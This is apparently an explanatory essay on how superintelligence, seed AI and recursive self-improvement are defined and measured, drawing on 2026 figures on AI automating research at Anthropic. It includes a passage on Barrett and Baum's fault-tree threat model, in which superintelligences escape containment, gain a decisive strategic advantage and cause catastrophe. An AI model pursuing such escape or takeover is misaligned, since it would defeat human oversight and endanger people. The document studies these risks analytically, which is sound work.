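A computing threshold is a weak test because it measures how much computing a developer uses rather than what the system can do. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes just over 10^26 operations today would take about a ninth as many in two years, and a developer could then build an equally capable system well below the legal threshold.

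Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence outright. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) dates the introduction of their bill to 3 September 2026. In their official summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define a superintelligence as a system that meets either of two conditions:

- Its cognitive abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a "broad range" of tasks, or it "can easily be modified" so that they do.
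- It is capable enough to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government.

Individuals who tried to get round the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved.

The first condition is far easier to meet than any of the forecasters' definitions. The bill would plausibly ban even Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI, which only has to match the median skilled adult. GPT-6 Astra might already qualify, depending on which humans it is compared with and how many tasks count as a "broad" range. The words "easily be modified" extend the ban further. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness (the software around the model), and a prosecutor could argue that changing the harness is an easy modification.

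The wording was stricter when the two sponsors promoted the bill on 23 September. *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Common Dreams) quotes a definition that requires AI to exceed human performance across "most domains", not just match it. The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) also uses "exceeds". This wording would exclude a system that only equals people, but it still doesn't specify which people the AI must outperform.

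The condition about disempowering humanity is more about power than intelligence, so a system could meet it while being worse than most people at many ordinary tasks. It is also the hardest part of the definition to check, because no regulator could test the ability directly, and people could still dispute evidence from simulations and smaller tests.

A low threshold is defensible because a law meant to prevent superintelligence has to cover systems that fall short of it, and a generous margin protects against mistakes in measuring them. But the bill's separate pause on "advanced" AI could provide that margin. Calling human-level AI "superintelligence" makes it harder for voters to know what Congress would ban, and for developers to know whether they are committing a crime. The bill has little chance in a Congress with a Republican majority, so the definition may not be tested in court soon.

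### A word for almost anything

Google DeepMind's researchers have published one of the most demanding definitions of superintelligence, but AI companies often make predictions about it without defining it. According to the ADM+S Centre's *What is AI superintelligence?*, Sam Altman said in 2024 that it might be only "a few thousand days" away (three thousand days is a little over eight years). The same article explains superintelligence broadly as anything more intelligent than humans. Nobody can score Altman's prediction until it comes with a threshold, because a system could meet that broad description years before it could outdo a whole research field.

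President Donald Trump uses the term even more loosely. In September 2026 he announced that he had directed his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents. According to Common Dreams, he said the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Used this way, the term covers any AI system, including an email spam filter, so a federal document that uses it may have nothing to do with machines that are smarter than people.

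## Is the real threshold the point at which AI can improve itself?

Forecasters and legislators mostly define their thresholds by comparing AI with people. But how quickly AI improves depends on how good it is at AI research, and an AI could be excellent at designing training methods even if it were very bad at other tasks, such as negotiating a lease. Some writers therefore start the takeoff at seed AI, an AI able to begin a chain of self-improvement that could lead to superintelligence.

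This starting point is attractive because it marks a change in what causes AI to improve. Until then, AI improves because people work on it, and people's brains change little from one decade to the next. Once AI does some of that work, each improvement also makes it better at making further improvements. Matching people at cooking or translation would not cause this change.

### From Yudkowsky to Bostrom

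Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI", according to LessWrong's *Seed AI*, which defines it as an AGI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. Such an AI would probably begin with very little intelligence and reach human level or beyond after many rounds of rewriting.

Yudkowsky's own early work, from about 2002, was more careful about what such a program could do by itself. In the first stage he described, the AI does no more than an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Later it improves a few of its own components, but the programmers still make nearly all the progress. Later still it makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who remain better at it. Some way beyond that, it reaches what he called open-ended self-improvement. Progress could then continue without any programmers, because by the time the AI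 has made all the improvements it can see, they have made it clever enough to see more.

A seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense is a kind of design, and it can exist for years while people do almost all the work on it. The threshold that matters for takeoff is open-ended self-improvement. Yudkowsky warned developers not to count on growing a mind from an unintelligent core, and thought their best strategy was to build general intelligence first.

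Bostrom's 2009 definition, by contrast, requires a seed AI to be already advanced. Bostrom still drew heavily on Yudkowsky. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) found that nearly all the core ideas of Bostrom's 2014 book had appeared in Yudkowsky's writing earlier or at about the same time, including the idea that self-modifying software is a very likely route to superintelligence.

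A "seed AGI" is a seed AI that is also general. By LessWrong's definition, "general" is redundant because a seed AI has to be an AGI anyway. The distinction matters if a narrow program could start self-improvement. A participant in the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 6* thinks one could, because a program that was very good at optimising algorithms could do the abstract task of working on its own code without knowing anything about the outside world. Goertzel, who builds AI systems, uses "AGI" for thinking machines with general ability at the human level and beyond. If a seed AGI has to be an AGI in that sense, it can't come before human-level AI.

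Writers also disagree about whether hardware counts. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) apply the term to AI that improves its hardware as well as its software, but note that Bostrom and others often restrict it to software. The difference affects how fast a seed AI could be expected to grow, because it could test a change to its code within minutes but would have to wait for a factory to make a new chip.

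A program that can change itself isn't necessarily a seed AI. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys several types of self-improving software and treats recursive self-improvement as the open-ended type, in which the improvements become more substantial over time. By contrast, an optimising compiler run on its own code produces a faster compiler, but a second run brings little or no further improvement.

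### Before or after human level?

Yudkowsky thought that AI might get good at improving itself well before it matched humans overall. He compared human programmers, who have no natural sense for code, to blind painters. If developers gave an AI something like sight for code, it might overtake human programmers while its general intelligence was still fairly primitive. The uneven abilities of real AI systems make this order plausible, though AI research also involves work other than programming, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

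AI could also reach human level before it can improve itself. A typical adult can't do AI research, so a machine that only just reached Bostrom's human baseline would add nothing to efforts to improve AI, and running a million copies wouldn't help much.

J. Storrs Hall gives a reason to doubt that even a machine as good as the best AI researchers could improve itself. Suppose that people are just clever enough to build a machine as clever as themselves. That machine should be able to build another at the same level, but it might not be able to build a better one. Hall calls the ability to improve without limit "universality", and leaves open the possibility that human intelligence isn't quite universal. Good avoids this problem in his argument for an intelligence explosion by starting with a machine that already surpasses everyone, including its designers.

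Hall's point is one of logic and seems less serious in practice. People have been improving AI for decades without reaching an obvious limit. If developers had a machine that equalled their best researchers, they could run many copies of it at high speed. It would be surprising if so much extra research achieved nothing, though it is unclear how much it would achieve.

### The first step to catastrophe

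Barrett and Baum use seed AI as the first step in a model of how superintelligence might cause a global catastrophe. The steps are:

1. Humans create a seed AI.
2. The seed AI improves itself recursively, which produces a takeoff of successively more intelligent AIs.
3. The takeoff results in one or more superintelligences.
4. The superintelligences gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity.
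5. They use this advantage to cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction.

Barrett and Baum set this out as a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out which combinations of failures could cause an accident, such as one at a nuclear power plant. A catastrophe requires six conditions to hold together. A takeoff to superintelligence must be possible, somebody must build a seed AI, and containment must fail. People must also fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI must not adopt safe goals of its own accord, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones. The model has no probabilities because they thought many of them were too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

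Putting seed AI first makes sense in a model of this kind because building it is the last step people take themselves. Review boards could steer researchers away from building one, and developers could add limits to prevent it from starting to improve itself.

Seed AI is a worse starting point for dating a takeoff. Barrett and Baum require a seed AI to be capable of becoming superintelligent through self-improvement, which may be impossible to verify at the time. If two AIs each make themselves slightly better five times, and then one gets stuck while the other goes on to become superintelligent, only the second was certainly a seed AI. On the day of the fifth improvement, nobody could have known which one would continue.

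### Google and the crossover

A seed AI might contribute very little to its own improvement at first. The crossover is a more demanding threshold, because most of the system's improvement must come from its own work. In *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace rephrases it as the point at which a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs.

She uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from that point. Suppose Google improves its search engine so that people find things 10% faster. Google's staff also use it, but if they spend 0.5% of their hours searching, the improvement saves only 0.05% of their time. Google then makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast as it otherwise would. Even a search engine that returned the right answer instantly would save the staff no more than 0.5% of their time.

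The feedback would be noticeable only if Google supplied most of what its staff relied on. Grace gives the example of Google also organising their meals and thoughts and driving their cars. If Google then made all these services 10% better at once, its employees might become nearly 10% more productive, and it would have reached the crossover. She finds this fairly hard to imagine, though easier for Google than for most projects.

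This is the basis of her objection to Bostrom. Most projects get the bulk of their inputs from other people, such as staff educated elsewhere and research published by others. Grace agrees with Bostrom that a human-level AI project would attract more money and researchers. But the effort going into all sorts of projects increases all the time without making them rival the rest of the world as a source of useful inputs.

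Outside help also weakens the feedback. Suppose the world contributes 1 unit of effort to a project and the project contributes 0.1. If the project doubles its own contribution, total effort rises from 1.1 to 1.2, or about 9%. If the project did all its own improving, the same doubling would double total effort. Grace modelled a project of each type, with the same starting size and initial growth rate. The self-sufficient project reached runaway growth much sooner, while the other didn't reach the crossover until its own contribution equalled the world's.

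An AI company is a much better candidate than a search company, because its product can do the kind of work that takes up most of its researchers' time. According to the AI Futures Project, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting in 2025 that AI labour was starting to speed up work there. But these companies still depend on outsiders for chips and electricity. Bostrom's definition counts only the work done to improve the system, so an AI that replaced every researcher in the company would have crossed over. Grace's version counts inputs of every kind, so the same AI might still be a long way short.

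### Each doubling has to be quicker than the last

Reaching the crossover isn't enough for an intelligence explosion. An AI could do all the work of improving itself and still improve more slowly every year, if each improvement were sufficiently harder to find than the one before. For growth to keep speeding up, each doubling of ability has to take less time than the previous one. The AI Futures Project measures this with a ratio called b:

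b = length of one doubling / length of the doubling before it

If the first doubling takes a year and b never changes, then

Time for n doublings = 1 + b + b² + … + b^(n−1) years

Ten doublings multiply ability by 1,024. How long they take depends enormously on b:

| b | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 hours | 2.0 years |
| 0.7 | 15 days | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
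| 1.2 | 5.2 years | 26 years |
| 2 | 512 years | 1,023 years |

Yudkowsky used the first row's value in a 1996 essay that Goertzel quotes. Computing speed was doubling every two years, so he supposed that AIs doing the research would need two years of their own time for each doubling. As in Chalmers's later example, each doubling of speed would halve the calendar time needed for the next. Using the estimates then available for computers and the brain, he calculated that the singularity would come in 2021. He later repudiated parts of the essay. Critics dispute its central assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work.

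b has a simple interpretation if a system does all the work on itself and its effort is proportional to its ability. Once its ability has doubled, the next doubling requires twice as much improvement, but the system also puts in twice as much effort, so the doubling takes as long as before unless improvement has become harder or easier. In this case, b is the factor by which the difficulty of improvement (the "recalcitrance" in Bostrom's equation) changes with each doubling. If b is 1.2, progress gets 20% harder every time the system's ability doubles.

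Benthall (2015) shows in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that if the difficulty of self-improvement rises in step with a system's ability, that ability eventually grows by the same amount each year, so each doubling takes about twice as long as the last. Difficulty could rise this way if the system made the easy discoveries first.

Benthall also argues that an AI can't get much better at prediction just by modifying itself. It could make its calculations faster and more accurate, but only until they were perfectly accurate and as fast as its hardware allowed. It can't sensibly improve its starting assumptions except by learning from data, and it has to get new data from the world. These limits are real, but he doesn't show that AI is anywhere near them. A program that uses only 0.1% of its hardware's potential could become a thousand times more efficient before reaching the hardware's speed limit.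 His argument is stronger against an AI that only rewrites its code than against one that can also buy chips and run experiments.

### Estimates of b

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published estimates of b for a special case in which AI has fully automated AI research and only its "research taste" improves from then on. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The estimates assume that computing power and coding ability stay fixed. They concern doublings in the AI's effect on the speed of research, which isn't the same as its general intelligence.

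In this case, b depends on two opposing trends. Ideas get harder to find as research advances, but AI gets better at finding them. In the median case the first trend is stronger and b is 1.2, but the uncertainty is large. In 38% of simulations b is below 1, so the doublings get faster, and in 17% it is below 0.7.

These estimates are much less dramatic than those behind *AI 2027*, which the same group had published eight months earlier. That forecast used values of b between 0.64 and 0.78. Most of the change seems to come from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The forecasters based the new figure on how fast AI had moved through the human range on various measures, so it assumes that those measures are a good guide to research taste, which is a strong assumption.

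The median is also closer to 1 than it may look. The AI Futures Project calculates it as

b = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

If the two numbers in the fraction were equal, b would be 1. An error of about a quarter in either number would be enough to change the median case from doublings that slow down to doublings that speed up. Nobody can estimate the relevant quantities that precisely, so we can't tell from these figures whether self-improvement would be explosive.

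The special case leaves out much that would make a real takeoff faster, such as the continued growth in computing power and the better coding that the full model includes. The full model gives a 38% chance (the same figure by coincidence) that takeoff will be as fast as the median in the earlier forecast, even though only 17% of simulations have a b as low as the earlier one. The forecasters looked into this briefly, and growth in computing power seemed to be the main reason takeoffs were faster than b alone would imply.

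Mathematically, b = 1 is a sharp boundary, because an infinite number of doublings fits into a finite time only if b is below 1. If b is 0.7, that time is three years and four months. But a takeoff needs only a limited number of doublings. Ten doublings take 9.6 years if b is 0.99 and 10.5 years if it is 1.01, so crossing the boundary makes little difference.

The length of the first doubling matters at least as much. If it takes a month instead of a year, ten doublings take only 26 months even when b is 1.2. Self-improvement could therefore produce a thousandfold increase in a little over two years even if each doubling took longer than the last. If the first doubling takes ten years, the same increase takes 32 years even when b is 0.7.

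When doublings get faster, the early ones take up most of the time, so the length of the takeoff depends heavily on where you start measuring. Suppose that b is 0.7, that the first doubling takes a year, and that AI becomes human-level at everything after five of the ten doublings. The takeoff then lasts 3.2 years from the start of self-improvement but less than six months from human level. Someone who waited for human-level AI before preparing would miss about 86% of the time available.

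### Hanson's objection

Self-improvement may not have a starting point. Robin Hanson has long argued that tools that help make better tools are nothing new. Grace explains in *Superintelligence 6* that Hanson asks why the argument for an explosion doesn't apply to other tools of this kind. His main example is Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and planned to use computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve itself. Engelbart's inventions were very influential, but they spread through the computer industry, and his laboratory never gained a large lead over everyone else.

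Hanson turned the example into a thought experiment in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined a company called UberTool, which seeks investment by claiming that its tools will all help improve one another until the company outgrows the rest of the economy. Most investors would ask why this company's tools were so much better at improving each other than everyone else's. Hanson thinks people should ask the same of an AI project.

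In the podcast episode *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), Hanson says the slow improvement of companies is a reason to start with a very low probability that an AI will suddenly improve itself beyond everyone's control.

Yudkowsky replies that none of these examples involves self-improvement in the strong sense. Engelbart's tools helped people work, but they didn't change the human brain, which makes the discoveries. People build on earlier knowledge, but their brains are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago. In a seed AI, the system that makes the discoveries would improve as well.

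This is a good reason not to assume that AI will grow as slowly as companies do. But it doesn't show that AI will grow faster, since the problems could get harder faster than the AI gets better at solving them. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in his early work, writing that the history of human culture sets neither a minimum nor a maximum speed for a seed AI. Hanson's examples are also still partly relevant, because an AI company buys chips, staff and electricity from the same economy as other companies.

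### Drexler's objection

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made a different objection in 2019. He accepted that AI could improve AI extremely quickly, but he didn't think any single machine would have to improve itself. AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as designing chips, searching for better algorithms and writing tests. A different program could automate each one, and none would need to be good at everything. Developers could speed up the whole process without building a seed AI.

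If Drexler is right, AI self-improvement has no single starting point. By 2017, researchers were already using AI to search for better neural network designs, though people still had to define what the programs should search for. Each newly automated task slightly speeds up the automation of others. Drexler also thought that people had become complacent by waiting for a self-improving agent when the feedback that could cause an intelligence explosion was already at work.

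His account fits later developments better than the picture of a program rewriting its own source code. A language model helps its developers write code and run experiments, and they use the results to train a new model rather than having the model edit itself.

One reply is to apply the threshold to a group of AIs instead of a single one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) replace recursive self-improvement with "intelligence recursion", in which a population of AIs designs the next generation without human help. They distinguish this from the current situation, in which AI assists human researchers. Takeoff would then start when AI development no longer needed people at any stage, even if no single AI could do all the work.

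Simple arithmetic supports putting a threshold there, even if automation is gradual. Suppose that AI does its share of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace:

Speed-up of research = 1 / (share still done by people)

Automating half of the work makes research twice as fast, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. The step from 90% to 99% removes far less human work than the first 90% did, but it increases speed more. So progress could seem gradual for years and then accelerate sharply as the last human tasks are automated, with no single invention marking the change.

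The formula exaggerates the effect, because research also has to wait for experiments to run, and experiments need computing power. The AI Futures Project expects further improvements in coding to matter less and less for this reason. The gap between the increase in research labour and the increase in research speed might be large. To illustrate their recursion, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. These copies would provide as much labour as a million human researchers, yet the overall speed-up they consider is only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

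## How would we know that AI research has been automated?

"Seed AI" is a poor milestone because nobody can be sure that a system qualifies until it has improved itself a great deal. Recent writers have mostly replaced it with milestones that describe how well an AI company would do without its programmers or researchers. These milestones remain thought experiments because no company will test them by removing its researchers. But in 2026 AI companies and outside evaluators published figures on how much of the research AI does and how quickly models are improving. These figures give some idea of which milestones AI has reached.

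### Coders, researchers and taste

The AI Futures Project divides AI research into coding and research taste, and defines three milestones:

- An automated coder can do all of an AI company's coding and so replace its whole coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher can also match the company's best researcher in research taste, which makes the human researchers obsolete too.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best researcher and the median one.

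Research taste, the skill of choosing and learning from experiments, matters because large experiments need a lot of computing power, which is scarce. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 100 large experiments a year. If the median researcher chooses them, 5 produce something useful, and if the best researcher does, 20 do. An AI that wrote all the code instantly would save staff time, but the laboratory could still run only 100 large experiments. An AI with the best researcher's taste would get four times as many useful results as the median researcher with the same computing power.

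The forecasters give each milestone a test. For the automated coder, they imagine an AI company as it was in December 2025 replacing all its human coders with the AI, which can use only 5% of the company's computing power. The AI passes if the company then progresses as fast as it would with human coders who had no AI help. This test is easier than it sounds because real coders in 2025 did have AI help, so a company that replaced them with an AI that only just passed might slow down.

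A superhuman AI researcher has to pass the same coding test. It must also match the research taste of a human staff who are all as skilled as the company's best researcher, and do so with only 1% of the computing power. Without such limits on computing power, a system could pass by using computers that the company needs for experiments.

The same group set a much harder standard for coding in its earlier forecast, *AI 2027*. A "superhuman coder" had to be as productive as a company would be with 30 times as many coders, each as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, before counting the gain in skill. An automated coder only has to equal the existing staff, so forecast dates for the two can't be compared directly.

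Under the forecasters' definition of a superintelligent AI researcher, a company could move the milestone much further away just by hiring more people. The forecasters measure the gaps in standard deviations, as they do for superintelligence in general, but here they compare the AI with the researchers at one company. At a company with 100 researchers, the best is about 2.3 standard deviations above the median, and the AI has to reach 7.0. At a company with 1,000 researchers of the same general quality, the best is about 3.1 above, and the AI has to reach 9.3. Only one researcher in 700 billion would reach 7.0, and only one in 10^20 would reach 9.3.

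### Can AI choose its own experiments?

Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI risk, tried to automate several large projects in early 2026 and described the results in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering). He wrote software to coordinate a team of AI agents and gave them two programming projects that might have taken people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. These projects suited the agents because they could write tests and revise the code until it passed, so bad decisions rarely did lasting damage.

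Greenblatt also gave the agents an AI research task, which was to improve something that people had already optimised well. This time they made as much progress as a strong human professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They were not very good at finding ideas or deciding which to investigate. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, and a lot of it waiting for runs to finish.

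He concluded that AI's taste and judgement were poor in many areas and improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. This is one person's experience, and he didn't reveal what the tasks were, but it suggests that a superhuman AI researcher could arrive substantially later than an automated coder.

Anthropic's figures are more favourable to AI. According to gentic.news, the company compared its models' choice of the next step in a research session with a person's. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. But choosing the next step is only a small part of research taste, and the figures came with a warning that people were still better at deciding which problems matter and recognising when an approach is a dead end. Beating a person's choice 64% of the time also doesn't show that a model can match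 the best researcher, which a superhuman AI researcher would have to do.

But AI may not need much taste to speed up research. Greenblatt thinks a lot of progress comes from fairly uninteresting work, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste would make a large difference. If he is right, AI research could accelerate sharply while people still supply most of the ideas.

### Removing the people

Ajeya Cotra proposed a more general test in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. It asks what would happen to output in some field if all the people suddenly stopped working. She defines three milestones:

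- Adequacy is the point at which AIs could make at least some progress without people, however slowly.
- Parity is the point at which losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing the people.
- Supremacy is the point at which progress would speed up if the people left.

Farming hasn't even reached adequacy. Tractors and combine harvesters greatly increase the harvest, but if nobody could do farm work, they would stand idle and everyone would starve. Chess is well past supremacy, because a person who plays alongside a strong program can only defer to it or make its play worse.

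The following invented figures show how one laboratory might pass through these milestones. Output is measured in units of research progress per year, and at every stage the laboratory's people could produce 80 units without AI.

| Stage | People and AIs together | AIs alone | Loss without people | Loss without AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 100% | 20% |
| Adequacy | 160 | 4 | 98% | 50% |
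| Parity | 240 | 84 | 65% | 67% |
| Cotra's 25% rule | 500 | 400 | 20% | 84% |
| Supremacy | 1,000 | 1,050 | none (5% gain) | 92% |

The two losses don't add up to 100% because people and AIs make each other more productive. At parity, the laboratory would still lose almost two thirds of its output without people, who are still better at many important parts of the work. At adequacy, the AIs have doubled what the people could do without them, from 80 units to 160, but would achieve almost nothing by themselves. So a large speed-up from AI isn't evidence that AI can do research alone.

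The 25% rule comes from a definition of the "full automation" of AI research that Cotra had used earlier in the year. Under that definition, AI research is fully automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. Cotra calls the figure "pretty arbitrary" and says it describes systems somewhat better than parity. With a limit of 10%, the laboratory in the fourth row would not meet the definition.

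In her terms, an automated coder is an AI that has reached parity in coding, meaning that it must do as well without human coders as human coders would do without AI. The AI Futures Project describes it as replacing the coding staff, but a company with one might still get more done by keeping its best programmers.

Cotra thought AI research was very close to adequacy but probably hadn't reached it. She expected that if teams of agents replaced everyone, they would get catastrophically stuck and progress would halt within weeks. But she wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing huge amounts of bad code for years might eventually advance the field a little.

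Nobody is likely to notice when AI reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research over to systems that could barely do it. A trial without human staff would have to last long enough for something to go wrong that the agents had to fix. If the staff took only a week off, the training runs they had already started would continue, and the laboratory might seem to manage well without them. A company could try a longer trial on a small project, but success there wouldn't show that agents could run the whole laboratory.

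### How much of the work does AI do?

The best-known figure for the automation of AI research comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which includes a prototype index of how much of the company's research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February.

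The index uses a scale by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch wanted a detailed list of AI research tasks because the standard American database of jobs describes them too broadly. According to Envisioning, Epoch's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Each task gets a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does everything with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads" and can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

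Anthropic found no work at level 5. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, meaning that Claude either led the work or did it together with people. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic therefore already has as many agents as Cotra imagined, but it also has people who direct them and help when they get stuck.

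A further problem is that Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, based on Slack messages and other internal records. Even if the ratings are right, the index doesn't show that AI research has reached adequacy. A task that Claude leads may still fail without its supervisor, and if even one essential task still needs a human, the whole laboratory would stop without people.

The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster the research is. If it were a share of working time, and the tasks that Claude leads took people no time, research would be 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times, as fast. To double the pace, people would also have to do the other 74% about 1.5 times as fast. Most of a doubling at Anthropic could therefore come from AI assisting people.

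Anthropic also reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's code, but that doesn't make Claude an automated coder. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* explains that human review has become the bottleneck. Without human reviewers, the company would have to trust unchecked code or find an AI that could check it as well as they do.

Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI also posted an update in early September on its efforts to automate research. By its own measurements, OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the intern and set the priorities, so OpenAI isn't claiming to have a superhuman AI researcher. The claim doesn't establish adequacy either, because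 somebody has to define the tasks. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher.

### A threshold based on speed

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that concerns the pace of progress and doesn't require AI to work alone. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that under the version in force since July, "dramatic acceleration" has two conditions:

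- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, by the time it reaches this threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). The company can test for the threshold without removing anyone, and would be warned before AI can do research alone. The laboratory in the table might cross the threshold around the time of adequacy, when AI had doubled the laboratory's output but could do hardly anything without people.

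In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that said it hadn't reached the threshold. AI was making research significantly faster, but the company didn't believe it had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic was less sure in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was an acceleration of just below two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

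The measurement is too uncertain for such a small difference from two to mean much. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning.

### METR's measurement

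METR then made its own estimate, for which its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main result, that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

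METR's overall estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-defined tasks, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

Anthropic's own estimates had been rising towards METR's figure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, mentions an estimate of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in that for a later Haiku model. METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic hasn't released. These models make it much less plausible that Anthropic's progress jumped once, when it developed Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old pace, as one could argue from the public models alone.

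The result still depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR also thinks that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. The policy sets a stricter standard, because it compares the present with the fastest sustained rate from before AI made much difference.

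Most of the benchmark tasks have answers that are easy to check. Greenblatt found AI much better at such tasks than at open-ended research, so the index may exaggerate how quickly models are improving at the work that matters most. The index also treats every point as an equal amount of progress. If points became easier to gain at the top of the scale, scores would rise faster even if research had not sped up.

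### Is AI the cause?

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours, METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, any of which might have started the acceleration, but didn't think they could explain why it had lasted so long. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

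On these figures, Anthropic could pass a test that requires progress to be twice as fast as in the past, but fail one that requires AI itself to double the pace. If progress used to run at a pace of 1 and now runs at 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. Progress would then be twice as fast as it used to be, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be today without AI.

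Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. The median respondent in a March poll of 130 research staff estimated that Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold, according to gentic.news. By October, users of the most capable internal model were estimating a gain of about twelvefold in informal Slack polls. METR considers the Slack polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, because the sample was small and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

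But the employees and METR could both be right. If 45% of a project's time is waiting that AI can't shorten, and everything else goes 12 times as fast, the whole project finishes only about twice as fast.

METR also found that most of the acceleration comes from researchers using AI as an assistant, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of METR's conclusions was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In his full reply, included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's findings but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. The assessment is therefore good evidence of acceleration, but it gives no reason to think that AI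 has reached parity or become a superhuman AI researcher.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but wasn't involved in the project and hadn't seen the unredacted version. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

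On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about where the company expects its research to go.

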